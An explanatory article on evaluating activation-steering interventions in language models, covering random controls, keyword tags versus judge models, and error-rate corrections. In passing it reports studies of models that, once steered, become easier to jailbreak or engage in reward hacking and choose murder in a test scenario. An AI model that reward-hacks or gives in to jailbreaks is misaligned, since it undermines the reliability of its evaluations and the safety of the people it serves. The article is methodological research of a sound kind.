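# Blind rubric scoring of language-model outputs against random controls: telling a change in behaviour from a change in formatting

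## What the evaluation has to show

Blind rubric scoring against random controls tests whether an intervention on a language model has changed the model's behaviour. An intervention is any deliberate change to the model, or to the text it works from, whose effect on the answers researchers want to measure. Raters score the answers using a rubric, a set of written instructions that defines each score, without knowing which answers came from the changed model. Some of the answers are random controls, which the model wrote under a random intervention of the same strength.

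The evaluation has to show a change in behaviour, meaning a change in what an answer advises, asserts, warns of or declines to do that would remain if the layout changed. Almost any intervention will alter the wording of some answers, so a difference in the text is weak evidence by itself. An answer that has gained headings and bullet points may look more careful while giving the same advice as before.

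### Answers with and without the intervention

In the basic experiment, researchers write a set of prompts and collect the model's answers without the intervention as an untreated baseline. Then they apply the intervention, put the same prompts to the model again and compare the two answers to each prompt. If they used different prompts in each condition, a difference between the prompts could be mistaken for an effect of the intervention. For example, nearly any model will give more warnings when asked about chest pain than when asked about banana bread.

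Each version of the set-up is a condition, and the target condition is the one the researchers make their claim about. The intervention in it may be fine-tuning (further training that alters the model's parameters) or a new system prompt (the standing instructions an operator places ahead of the user's message). If a firm adds a line about legal care to its system prompt and the answers come back with more warnings in bold type, it needs to find out whether the advice changed or only its appearance. A laboratory that has altered the model's internals has the same problem.

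Researchers have worked out these controls in most detail for steering. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Steering adds a fixed vector of the same length to the activations at a chosen layer while the model writes. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the operation as h ← h + αd, where h is the activations, d is the direction of the push and α is its strength. If the activations were only the three numbers (2, 0, 1), the direction (0, 1, 0) and the strength 3, the model would carry on from (2, 3, 1). A negative strength pushes the opposite way.

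A common way to find a steering direction is contrastive activation addition. Researchers run the model on pairs of examples, one showing the behaviour and one lacking it, subtract the second example's activations from the first's, and average the differences across pairs. The appeal is largely practical. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that steering vectors usually need less data than fine-tuning, leave the model's parameters unchanged and take little compute to apply. But *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that later work has dampened early optimism about steering, because it does not work equally well everywhere.

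The evaluation also has to account for steering strength, because strong enough steering damages the model regardless of what the direction is meant to represent. Anthropic varied the strength between −20 and 20 and found that capabilities fell significantly outside the range from −5 to 5.

### Four explanations of a difference

If the answers in the target condition score higher for caution than the untreated ones, the content of the direction may be responsible, as the researchers hope. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) reports a clear case with Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open model from Google. A vector for analogies raised the study's score from about 3.22 to 3.94, while random vectors of the same length left it at about 3.22.

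A general disturbance to the model can also change a score. A model's later layers learned to work with the activations that its earlier layers normally produce, and a large enough push in any direction gives them unusual inputs. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered a 32-billion-parameter model as it wrote stories, using a direction meant to control the share of "social" events, which change relations between characters. A random direction alone lowered that share by 6.58 percentage points at the second-highest of six strengths and by 7.81 at the highest.

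The consequence for the comparison is easiest to see in symbols. Write T for the average score in the target condition, U for the untreated average and R for the average under random control. Then

T − U = (T − R) + (R − U).

The last term is the effect of a random push. When Jung and colleagues steered against social events at the second-highest strength, the share was 24.36 points lower than in the untreated stories, but only 17.78 points lower than in the random control. When they steered towards social events, it was 17.13 points higher than in the untreated stories and 23.70 points higher than in the random control. Comparing only with the untreated stories would therefore have overstated the first effect and understated the second. They used a single random direction, which is weak evidence of what random pushes do in general.

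*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) steered Qwen3-14B, an open model, against sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong) and used 320 random directions as controls. The directions were matched by how much each one disturbed the model's output on neutral prompts, rather than by length. On average, the random directions produced 26.5% of the target direction's effect, and they moved the score the same way as the target did. In the stories, random directions lowered the score whichever way the researchers steered, and in the analogy study they had no visible effect. An evaluator cannot know in advance which of these will happen and has to measure it.

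The difference could also come from formatting, meaning visible layout such as headings, bullets, bold type, tables and line breaks. A steering direction may change the layout along with the intended behaviour, and a rater who sees a bold heading over a list of steps may give the answer credit for care it does not contain. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) documents a related confusion in multiple-choice tests. It keeps the steering fixed and reassigns the meanings of the answer options. If steering acts on meaning, the model should choose whichever option now has the intended meaning. In some cases the model instead favoured the position that the intended answer had occupied when the researchers extracted the direction, and how often this happened varied with the model and the task. This error involves option labels rather than layout, but here too an evaluator could mistake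 an effect on the form of the answer for an effect on its content.

Sampling noise is another source of variation, because models usually pick each token by a weighted random draw. Two runs on the same prompt therefore differ even without an intervention. Jung and colleagues generated a new set of 100 untreated stories for each strength they tested. One set averaged 3.61 social events per story and another 3.67, and the gap would probably have been wider with ten stories per set. Researchers can avoid the random draw by using greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used greedy decoding and added a run at zero strength to detect any drift between the copy of the model under study and the one that produced the original answers. Greedy decoding does not remove all accidental differences, since a slight intervention can change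 one early word and, through it, the rest of the answer.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A direction can make a model somewhat more cautious, increase its use of bullet points and disturb it slightly, so the evaluation has to measure how much of the difference comes from the claimed change in behaviour.

### Three answers to one question

Layout and advice can easily change independently of each other, as three invented answers illustrate. A tenant asks, "My landlord has kept my whole deposit for cleaning. I left the flat clean and I have photos. What should I do?"

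Answer A:

> You could write to your landlord, attach your photos, and ask for an itemised list of the cleaning costs within two weeks. If you hear nothing, you could take the dispute to the deposit scheme or the small claims court.

Answer B:

To get your deposit back, you could write to your landlord, attach your photos, and ask for an itemised list of the cleaning costs and a reply within two weeks. If you hear nothing, you can take the dispute to the deposit scheme or the small claims court.

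Answer C:

> I wouldn't write to your landlord about the deposit yet, because your letter could count against you later. I'd also keep your photos to yourself for now and pay for an hour with a housing lawyer. If the lawyer sees a risk of losing, I'd let the deposit go.

B has the same words as A, with a heading and bullets added. A tenant who follows A or B writes to the landlord tonight, while a tenant who follows C does not and may end up giving the money away. B and C have the same heading and the same number of bullets, so a program that counts visible features would group them together and separate them from A. A sound evaluation has to rate B and C as alike in structure, and A and B as alike in caution.

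### An invented evaluation of everyday advice

The following evaluation is also invented. A research team uses contrastive activation addition to build a direction from pairs of answers, one written like a solicitor and the other like a well-informed friend. The team claims that steering along this direction makes a model's everyday advice more cautious and more legalistic. But solicitors tend to use numbered points, so the direction may represent this formatting as well as their caution.

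The team writes 60 prompts that ask for ordinary advice, about withheld deposits, late parcels, a neighbour's tree and the like. The model answers all 60 in each of 101 conditions:

| Condition | Number of conditions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated baseline | 1 | 60 |
| Target direction | 1 | 60 |
| Random directions, equal in length to the target | 99 | 5,940 |
| Total | 101 | 6,060 |

The team adds the vector at the same layer and strength in every steered condition and keeps the sampling settings fixed throughout. Raters who do not know which condition produced an answer score it from 1 to 5 on three separate dimensions: structure (roughly, how much the layout organises the answer), caution (how much it warns and hedges) and legalism (how much it leans on legal terms and remedies). One rater scoring every answer would produce 18,180 scores. Averaging over the 60 prompts gives each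 condition one figure per dimension.

The competing explanations predict different patterns in those figures. If any push of this size makes the model more cautious, caution will rise under the random directions as well as under the target. If the target direction mostly changes formatting, structure will rise, and any rise in caution should shrink when the answers are rescored with the formatting removed. Sampling noise will make all the averages vary, including the untreated one. To support the team's claim, caution and legalism must rise more under the target than under random directions, and must stay higher after the formatting is removed.

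### The 2024 requirements and what became of them

Steering evaluations were once held to a much lower standard. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (October 2024), Pres, Ruis and colleagues complained that the field relied on subjective demonstrations, and they set out four requirements. An evaluation should use open-ended answers like those the model will give in practice. It should consider the probability the model assigned to its words as well as the words themselves. It should allow comparison across different behaviours, which counts of topic words do not, and it should compare the steered model with an informative baseline.

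The researchers steered Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat to accept correction from its users, then asked it to authorise a change to its tone. The model chose yes when the question listed yes and no as options, but without the options it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation. In another test, they steered the model towards short-sighted choices, and it wrote that it would rather wait a year for a better car. But at the deciding word, "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, so another random draw could easily have reversed the answer.

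Pres and colleagues then measured how steering changed the likelihood of prewritten continuations, some showing the target behaviour and some its opposite. A method for truthfulness made truthful continuations more likely and untruthful ones less likely. The short-sightedness vector made both kinds less likely. A general disturbance to the model could produce that pattern, but the study couldn't check this because it compared steering with the unmodified model and not with a random direction. The researchers acknowledged that the test also fell somewhat short of the first requirement, because GPT-4 had written the continuations.

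Later results support the call for open-ended testing. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) took steering that had worked on two-option questions and tested it on free answers. Sycophancy changed as intended, with an average score of 1.35 under negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 under positive steering. Hallucination, the invention of facts, rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 under both negative and positive steering, which suggests that the steering disturbed the model's output more than it controlled the behaviour.

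For comparison across behaviours, *SteeringControl* (2025) assembled 17 datasets. Baselines have moved beyond what the 2024 paper required. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) sets its target vector against several others of the same length, a random one among them. Tan and colleagues go further and build the control into the score. A judge model, which is a language model used as a rater, grades the untreated, steered and randomly steered answers from 0 to 4 for the target concept, without knowing which is which. The steered answers earn credit only for their margin over the better of the two controls:

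steering score = 100 × max(0, (target − max(untreated, random)) / 4).

A direction that does no better than a random one scores zero. Even a direction that outperforms random ones by a good margin may have side effects, so the evaluation should check for them. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) found that a model steered to refuse fewer harmless requests still refused harmful ones on standard tests, but was much easier to jailbreak, or trick into answering harmful requests.

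Researchers have adopted the requirement about likelihoods less consistently. Luo and colleagues measure the model's preference between answers and also have people rate free text, while Tan and colleagues and Jung and colleagues judge the effect of steering from the finished text. The result of an evaluation based on finished text depends on how a person or program scores that text.

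## Why keyword tags are weak evidence

The easiest way to score finished text is with a keyword tag, a label that a program assigns because a text contains, or lacks, words or phrases on a list. To tag answers for caution, researchers might list "important to note", "disclaimer" and "be careful". For legalism, they might list "liability", "legal advice" and "consult a lawyer". The program searches every answer for these strings, ignoring capitals, and usually assigns the label after a single match. Researchers then use the share of labelled answers in each condition to measure how cautious or legalistic the model was.

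A keyword rule can look more trustworthy than it is because it is perfectly precise. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that counts an answer as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Any two people would apply that rule identically and learn nothing about the model's safety. "Important to note" is a far better sign of caution than "hibiscus" is of danger, but someone still has to read a sample of answers to find out how reliable it is.

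### False alarms and misses

A keyword tag gives a false positive when a listed phrase is used for another purpose. "It is important to note the meter reading before you hand back the keys" is an instruction to a tenant to write down a number. "An old boiler is a liability in winter" has nothing to do with law. "You don't need to consult a lawyer for this" contains a phrase from the legalism list but advises the opposite.

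A keyword tag misses the behaviour when the model expresses it in words that are not on the list. In the deposit example, answer C tells the tenant to hold off and see a lawyer first. It is the most cautious of the three answers, but it contains none of the six listed phrases.

*sudoLLM* (2025) ran into both errors. It instructed its models to refuse unsafe requests with one set message, which ended by telling the user to consult a lawyer or doctor, but the models produced many variations that an exact match would miss. A filter that looked for words like "sorry" marked an answer as a refusal because it began "I am sorry to hear about the discomfort you are feeling", although medical advice followed. *sudoLLM* replaced string matching with a judge model.

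Adding phrases to the list reduces misses but usually increases false alarms. The refusal list in *Mind the Inconspicuous* (2024) includes "helpful", "respectful", "instead of" and "important to note", so an answer that recommends a helpful neighbour would count as a refusal. The list also includes "Disclaimer:" in bold but not in plain type. A tag with such an entry responds directly to formatting, so researchers could not use it to distinguish a change in layout from a change in behaviour.

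### Eight evaluators on the same answers

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, measured how often these errors occur. They ran eight evaluators from published research on the same set of answers, which two Llama models had given to harmful requests. The first author also labelled 1,040 of the answers as harmful or not, without seeing the evaluators' results.

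One of the eight was a list of 37 refusal phrases. An answer counted as harmful if it contained none of them. The human annotator found 48 harmful answers. The list missed 7 of these and flagged 27 that the annotator had judged harmless, so it was right about 41 of the 68 answers it flagged.

Each of the 7 missed answers complied with a harmful request but must also have contained at least one phrase on the list. The list includes "never" and "is not", which might appear in almost any long answer. The program also matches strings of characters rather than whole words, so it finds "never" in "nevertheless" and "is not" in "this notice". The false hits arise because an answer can be harmless without refusing. When asked for fake news, one model wrote a headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and added that it was false, and the program counted this answer as harmful.

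The table shows the results for all eight. Kappa here measures agreement with the human labels, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Evaluator | Harmful answers missed (of 48) | Harmless answers added | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal word list | 7 | 27 | .69 |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 3 | 20 | .79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | .65 |
| OpenAI Moderation (classifier) | 35 | 45 | .21 |
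| Judge model, 1–5 scale, no stated criteria | 16 | 16 | .65 |
| Judge model, yes or no, no stated criteria | 10 | 12 | .76 |
| Judge model, 0–10 scale, stated criteria | 7 | 24 | .71 |
| Judge model, yes or no, stated criteria | 9 | 8 | .81 |

The word list did better than two trained classifiers, so replacing a tag with a model does not guarantee an improvement. OpenAI Moderation, for example, flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. The judge model that gave yes-or-no verdicts under stated criteria agreed best with the annotator. This gives some support to written scoring instructions, although the four judge prompts also differed in other ways.

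The choice of cutoff could change the result even when the scores stayed the same. When Wan and colleagues counted a score of 3 or more from the 1–5 judge as harmful, 4.6% of answers qualified, compared with 1.3% when they counted only the maximum score. With the 0–10 judge, the share stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% across cutoffs, because most of its scores were near the two ends of the scale.

The choice of evaluator also affected which model looked worse. Human labellers judged 4.2% of Llama 2's answers and 5.0% of Llama 3's to be harmful, a difference well within chance. The HarmBench classifier flagged 4.4% and 1.9%, which made Llama 3 look safer, though the gap was not significant after correction for the number of tests. OpenAI Moderation flagged 3.5% and 7.7%, a significant gap that made Llama 3 look more dangerous. Both evaluators made more mistakes on Llama 3's answers than on Llama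 2's, but in opposite directions. HarmBench missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 harmful answers, while OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 of Llama 3's harmless ones.

All the figures for misses and additions depend on the labels of one annotator, who wrote the criterion after a pilot round. Another person might have labelled some answers differently, and the researchers call the labels a reference point rather than the truth. But the disagreement among the evaluators doesn't depend on those labels. All eight gave the same verdict on 928 answers and split on the other 112. If the question has a single right answer, at least one evaluator must be wrong about each of those 112.

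### How unequal errors create a false effect

Two rates describe the errors of any yes-or-no tag. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of answers with the behaviour that receive the tag. Specificity (Sp) is the share of answers without the behaviour that do not receive the tag. The list of refusal phrases had a sensitivity of 85% (41 of 48) and a specificity of 97% (965 of 992). Two-fifths of its hits were still wrong, because harmless answers outnumbered harmful ones by about twenty to one.

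Suppose a share p of a condition's answers are truly cautious. The tag picks up a fraction Se of these, and it also picks up a fraction 1 − Sp of the remaining answers by mistake. The rate that the researchers observe is therefore

observed rate = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp).

If the tag has the same error rates in both conditions, subtracting one observed rate from the other gives

observed difference = (Se + Sp − 1) × true difference.

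With a sensitivity of .85 and a specificity of .90, the measured difference is .75 times the true one, so a true rise of 12 points would look like a rise of 9. These error rates shrink a real effect but don't create one where the true difference is zero.

The trouble starts when the intervention changes the error rates. Imagine that steering makes the model put a "Disclaimer" heading over quite ordinary advice while leaving the advice alone. "Disclaimer" is on the caution list, so more of the incautious answers now receive the tag, and specificity falls from .90 to .70. The true rate of caution is .30 in both conditions, and sensitivity stays at .85. With 200 answers in each condition, the counts are:

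| | Untreated baseline | Target condition |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious answers that receive the tag | 51 of 60 | 51 of 60 |
| Other answers that receive the tag | 14 of 140 | 42 of 140 |
| All answers that receive the tag | 65 of 200 (32.5%) | 93 of 200 (46.5%) |

Measured by the tag, caution rises 14 points, although no answer has become more cautious. Collecting more answers would only make the researchers more confident in the wrong figure. Random controls would expose the error only if the random directions also happened to produce disclaimer headings. Otherwise, their rates would stay near 32.5%, and the target direction would appear to pass the test.

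Unequal errors can also hide a real effect. If the true rate of caution rose from 30% to 42% but the steered model expressed it in less familiar phrases, the tag's sensitivity might fall from 85% to 60%. With specificity at 90% throughout, the observed rate would fall slightly, from 32.5% to 31.0%.

Steering can change how a model words a behaviour without changing the behaviour. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) steered Gemma-2-9B-IT on 50 harmful prompts with a direction built to make it refuse by claiming inability. Refusals that gave this reason rose from 6 to 26, and the model still refused almost every prompt. Asked about human taxidermy, it began "I cannot provide you with procedures" before steering and "As an AI, I don't have personal experiences" afterwards. A keyword list that included "I cannot" but not "As an AI" could have recorded this change as a drop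 in refusals.

### Correcting the observed rate

Researchers who know a tag's error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

p = (observed rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to judge models. In the invented case, it gives (.325 + .90 − 1) / .75 = .30 for the baseline and (.465 + .70 − 1) / .55 = .30 for the target condition, so the false effect disappears.

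The correction worked because it used each condition's own error rates. If the team had measured those rates only on untreated answers, its estimate for the target condition would have been (.465 + .90 − 1) / .75 = 48.7%. The correction would then have increased the false effect from 14 points to almost 19.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports the same failure with real data. A judge model marked two models' answers to biology questions right or wrong. Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared pair of error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model avoided this confident wrong answer but gave an interval from −63.5 to +52.8 points, too wide to be useful in practice.

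The intervals were so wide because the judge was poor. On Gemma 3's answers, Se + Sp − 1 was only .09, and the correction divides by this number, which magnifies every error in the numerator. If it is zero, because the tag is applied equally often whether or not the behaviour is present, the correction has no solution, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) excludes that case from its analysis.

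The formula can also return impossible values. With a specificity of .90, the tag should wrongly mark 10% of answers as cautious even if none are, so an observed rate of 6% gives a negative estimate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero, which removes the negative value but adds no information. In one batch in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge model flagged nothing, and no correction could recover the number of problems in it.

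### When a tag is good enough

With keyword tags, a program can search thousands of answers in seconds, at almost no cost, and return the same result every time. Anyone can read the keyword list and see why an answer received its label, which is much harder with a judge model. Tags also work reasonably well when a behaviour has a small, stable vocabulary. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) looked for words such as "undefined" and "no solution" in answers to unanswerable questions, and an audit of 4,500 outputs found only 4 false positives. The study still switched to a rubric for its later headline results.

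Refusals are the best-known case. In *SCANS*, Cao, Yang and Zhao (2024) steered models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. They hired three people with no connection to the paper to judge the answers of two 7-billion-parameter models, found that string matching came close to the human judgements, and concluded that it was sufficient for their purposes. But they compared refusal rates, which can agree even when string matching mislabels individual answers, because false alarms and misses can cancel out. They also remarked that steered models may refuse in more fixed phrases, which their list of refusal strings covered well. If so, the list caught a larger share of refusals after steering than before, and an average over both conditions would not show the difference.

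Other checks gave similar but less favourable results. For *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, three of the researchers labelled answers to 450 prompts. On the 401 answers where all three agreed, string matching gave the same label 90.0% of the time and a trained classifier 96.3%. Leaving out the ambiguous answers probably made both methods look more accurate than they would be in use. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) reported that its list caught most refusals of harmless prompts but differed slightly from human labels on harmful ones, so error rates can vary with the prompts as well as with the model.

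A check on one set of models may not hold for another. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, cite the SCANS check to support their use of string matching on models before and after safety training. For Gemma before that training, string matching gave a refusal rate of 0.4% on harmless prompts, while a safety classifier gave 3.2%. They attribute the lower rate to the model's lack of stock refusal phrases. The classifier was designed to detect unsafe content, not refusals, so its figure is also unreliable. But if their explanation is right, safety training, which they wanted to study, also changed the sensitivity of string matching.

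Caution and legalism are harder to tag by keyword than refusal. Chat models often refuse in stock phrases, but a model can be cautious by recommending a delay, leaving out a risky option or asking a question first, and no short list of keywords covers all of these. The good results for refusal tags are therefore weak evidence that a caution tag works.

A keyword tag is enough when the claim is about the words themselves. If a firm's system prompt requires every answer to include "This is not legal advice", a text search can show whether the model complied. A program can also count headings and bullets, as long as nobody presents the count as a measure of caution. Tags can also serve as a first pass. In *Think Before Refusal* (2025), a program searched the answers for refusal phrases, and human judges then reviewed them. Such a review has to include answers without a match, because checking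 only the matches would reveal false alarms but not misses.

For any claim about behaviour, the team should check the tag separately in each condition. It should draw answers at random from the untreated baseline, the target condition and the random controls, and have people label them without knowing the condition or the tag's result. It can then compare the tag's sensitivity and specificity across conditions. When 30% of answers are truly cautious, a drop of only about 7 points in specificity produces a false rise of 5 points in the share tagged as cautious. Fiedler recommends reporting both rates with their confidence intervals and weakening the claim if they differ between the things compared.

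This checking removes much of the saving. In the invented evaluation, each condition has only 60 answers. If 18 of them are cautious and the tag picks up about 85% of those, the estimate of the tag's sensitivity has a margin of error of roughly 16 percentage points, even after people have labelled all 60. The team can then use those labels, instead of the tag, to estimate how many answers are cautious.

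## Choosing random controls and deciding how many

Accurate scores can show that a model's answers differ from the untreated baseline, but they don't show why. A push on the model's activations can change the length, fluency, layout or tone of its answers as well as the behaviour named in the claim.

In *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* (2026), researchers steered Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, with a direction built from 270 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model that a script would check its answer, and the other said that a person would judge it. On competition mathematics problems, steering strongly towards the human grader made the model more likely to leave its answer out of the required box, or to chat about the problem without committing to an answer. A program that marked only boxed answers would have counted both changes as worse mathematics,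 so the researchers also had a judge model look for the right answer anywhere in the text.

There are several kinds of random control, and they test different explanations.

### What each control rules out

| Control | What it has in common with the target | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector of equal length | Layer and length of the push | Any push of this length changes the score |
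| Vector from shuffled labels | The above, plus the source texts and the method | The texts or the method produce the effect, whatever the labels |
| Vector from an unrelated contrast | Layer, length, method and a real difference in meaning | Any meaningful direction changes the score |
| Random dictionary feature | Layer, length and a pattern found in the model's own activations | Any pattern the model uses changes the score |
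| Shuffled or irrelevant text, for prompts | Position and amount of added text | Any added text changes the score |

A random vector is the easiest control to make. A program draws one number from a normal distribution for each activation in the layer, then rescales the resulting vector to the target's length. The overlap between two vectors is measured by their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In a layer with 4,096 activations, the cosine between a random vector and the target is typically about 1/√4,096, or .016, in magnitude. Jung and colleagues removed this small overlap by subtracting the part of their random vector that lay along the target.

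Shuffled labels test the way the team built its direction. Suppose the team used 100 pairs of answers. To make a control, it reverses the subtraction in 50 randomly chosen pairs, subtracting the solicitor's activations from the friend's, and averages the differences again. Any difference shared by all the pairs cancels, and what remains comes from chance features of these particular texts. If this control also makes the model more cautious, the contrast between solicitors and friends can't be the reason.

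The team has to reverse exactly half of the pairs so that the part common to all the differences cancels. Suppose there are 100 pairs, each difference has a length of 10, and their average, the target vector, has a length of 6. With 50 reversals, the remainder left by chance has a length of about √((10² − 6²)/100) = 0.8, so the team must stretch it 7.5 times to match the target. If the team tossed a coin for each pair, it might reverse only 45. A tenth of the common part would then survive, with a length of 0.6, and the control would have a cosine of 0.6/√(0.6² + 0.8²) = 0.6 with the target. The stretched control would therefore contain a weaker version of the vector it was meant to exclude.

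Neither of these controls has a meaning, so a target may outperform them only because meaningful directions have larger effects than meaningless ones. Vectors from unrelated contrasts test this possibility. A commenter on the automated-grading post suggested "top shelf" against "bottom shelf", and said that if such vectors had as much effect as the grader vector, the sensible conclusion would be that language models are just weird in this way. The researchers agreed that they needed these baselines.

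Finding an unrelated contrast takes some care. Another commenter rebuilt the grader direction and measured its cosine with other contrasts. Anxious against relaxed gave −.006 and ruthless against ethical gave .018, about as low as random vectors would give. But a contrast between a computer program and a person who would merely archive the answer gave .535, although it had nothing to do with grading. A terse, highly structured style against a warm, conversational one gave .342, so the grader direction overlapped with a difference in layout and tone.

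The invented team has a similar worry about its own direction. To test it, the team could take plain pieces of advice, rewrite each one with numbered points, and build a vector from those pairs. If this layout vector raised caution scores as much as the target vector did, the claim about solicitors would be in doubt. A low cosine between the two vectors would be reassuring but not decisive, since later layers can turn quite different vectors into similar text.

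A closely related contrast can show which part of a target affects behaviour. "Automated grading" was a loose name for a mixture of two directions, because the prompts contrasted a script that checked for a correct answer with a person who rated overall quality. The commenter separated the machine-versus-human direction from the correctness-versus-quality direction and steered with each. At the weaker of two strengths, the rate of murder in a test scenario was .72 under both negative and positive steering with the machine-versus-human direction. Steering with the correctness-versus-quality direction moved it from .56 to .78. The machine-versus-human direction had the larger effect on reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the stated test at the expense of a good answer.

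If the team uses random features from a sparse autoencoder as controls, it doesn't have to think up contrasts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers can draw directions from this dictionary at random and rescale them to the target's length. Some entries may concern warnings or law, so the team should decide how to exclude those before it sees any results. The method also requires a dictionary trained on the same model and layer, and for many models nobody has published one.

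When the intervention is a prompt, the controls are other pieces of text. Suppose the firm's new line is "Take care with legal matters and mention any risks." An irrelevant line of similar length, such as one about office opening hours, tests whether any addition changes the answers. A shuffled version, "risks matters any with care mention legal and Take", keeps the vocabulary but loses the grammar. This is a strict control, because the words "legal" and "risks" may be enough to make the model more careful. If the shuffled line works as well as the original, the words have an effect but arranging them as an instruction adds nothing. The firm could also try an instruction on a different subject, such as "Take care with measurements and mention any metric equivalents." For fine-tuning, the equivalent control is the same amount of training on unrelated examples.

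### Equal length does not mean equal disturbance

Two vectors of the same length can disturb a model to very different degrees, because its later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. Suppose, as a simplification, that they respond to only 100 of a layer's 4,096 dimensions. A random vector spreads its length evenly over all 4,096, so only √(100/4,096), or about 16%, of its length lies in those 100. A target vector of the same length, built from real text, might lie almost entirely within them. The random vector would then be about a sixth as strong in practice.

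Jung and colleagues found a severe case in a pilot with Google's Gemma-4-31B-it, where they generated 30 stories per condition at each of six steering strengths. At the third-highest strength, the judge model flagged 22 of the 30 stories as degenerate when they steered towards social events and 29 when they steered against them. At the two highest strengths, every story steered in either direction was degenerate and contained no events. A random vector of the same length produced no degenerate stories at any strength.

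A story without events counted as having a social share of zero, so at the second-highest strength the share fell from 23.67% to zero in both steered conditions. Someone who saw only this fall and the intact random control might have concluded that the direction strongly controlled social events, when it had actually stopped the model from writing stories.

*From Geometry to Behavior* reports a milder version. Steering the Gemma-2 models towards analogies worked best at a strength of 1.0, and scores collapsed at 1.5 and above. Random vectors of the same length, tested on the 9-billion-parameter model, did not change the score at strengths up to 2.0. The researchers traced one kind of collapse to the direction for the word "Imagine", which made up about a tenth of the original vector's length and dominated the output at high strengths. They removed that component before the main tests. A random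 vector is unlikely to promote one word so strongly.

An equal-length control can therefore be too gentle, and a target may outperform it only by disturbing the model more. The remedy is to match the controls by disturbance, as Luo and colleagues did. One common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the model's probabilities for the next token before and after the push:

D = Σ p(t) × ln(p(t) / q(t)).

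Here p(t) is the untreated probability of token t, q(t) is its probability under the push, and the sum runs over all tokens. If a push changes the probabilities of two tokens from .80 and .20 to .60 and .40, D is about .09. The team would average D over many positions in neutral prompts, where caution hardly comes up. For small pushes, D grows roughly with the square of the strength. If the target scores .09 and a random vector scores .01, the random vector needs about three times its current strength to match the target. The team should then measure D again.

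Matching by disturbance can also make the test too strict. Some of the target's disturbance may be the claimed behaviour itself, even on neutral prompts, and scaling a random vector to three times its length may push the model well outside its normal range. The two methods err in different directions, so a result that holds under both is much more convincing than one that holds only under equal length. The team can measure D for every control without raters, before anyone scores an answer.

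Reversing the target vector's sign is another check that takes little extra work, and it keeps the vector's length exactly the same. *From Geometry to Behavior* reports that subtracting its vector on prompts that naturally invite analogies lowered the rating for analogies from 3.22 to 2.41, while adding it to plain prompts raised the rating. A general disturbance would be unlikely to produce these opposite effects. In the Gemma pilot, by contrast, both signs lowered the social share at the third-highest strength, by 11.68 and 13.88 points.

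### Why random directions moved some results and not others

For their main experiment, Jung and colleagues used OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model that had responded as intended in the pilot. They trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's activations whether the next event in a story would be social, and used the classifier's weights to get their steering direction. They gave the model a single prompt, "Write a long story", and applied steering at the end of the prompt and at every token after it. They compared four conditions: no steering, steering towards social events, steering away from them, and steering along one random direction. They generated 100 stories per condition at each of six strengths, using the same random seeds, and a judge model labelled the events without being shown the condition.

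The table gives differences in the social share, in percentage points. For the four weaker strengths, the first column of differences comes from subtracting one of the study's published comparisons from another.

| Strength (multiple of the smallest) | Random minus untreated | Towards social minus random | Against social minus random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.55 | +0.81 | −0.43 |
| 2 | −1.95 | +3.53 | −0.42 |
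| 4 | −2.75 | +8.60 | −2.86 |
| 8 | −3.05 | +6.65 | −10.64 |
| 16 | −6.58 | +23.70 | −17.78 |
| 32 | −7.81 | +33.88 | −24.88 |

The random direction had very little effect at low strengths, but lowered the share more and more as the strength increased. At the two highest strengths, the 95% confidence intervals for its effect excluded zero (−11.16 to −1.92 and −12.85 to −2.66), though the target's effect was still much larger than that of this particular random direction.

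The row for strength 8 shows the problem with using only one random direction. Steering towards social events raised the share by only 3.60 points over the untreated stories, which could easily have been chance (p = .153). The difference from the random direction was 6.65 points (p = .006), but nearly half of that arose because the random direction lowered the share. Another random direction might have raised the share by three points, leaving almost no difference. Jung and colleagues call their single direction a limited control.

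The random vectors in *From Geometry to Behavior* had no visible effect, but that study used a different measure. A judge model rated the model's explanations for analogies, fluency and relevance to the question, and the reported score was the harmonic mean of the three, an average that low ratings pull down. A combined score can stay the same while its parts change, for example if a random vector makes answers slightly less fluent and slightly richer in analogies. Averaging over several random vectors can also hide opposite effects. An evaluator should therefore report each control separately on each dimension.

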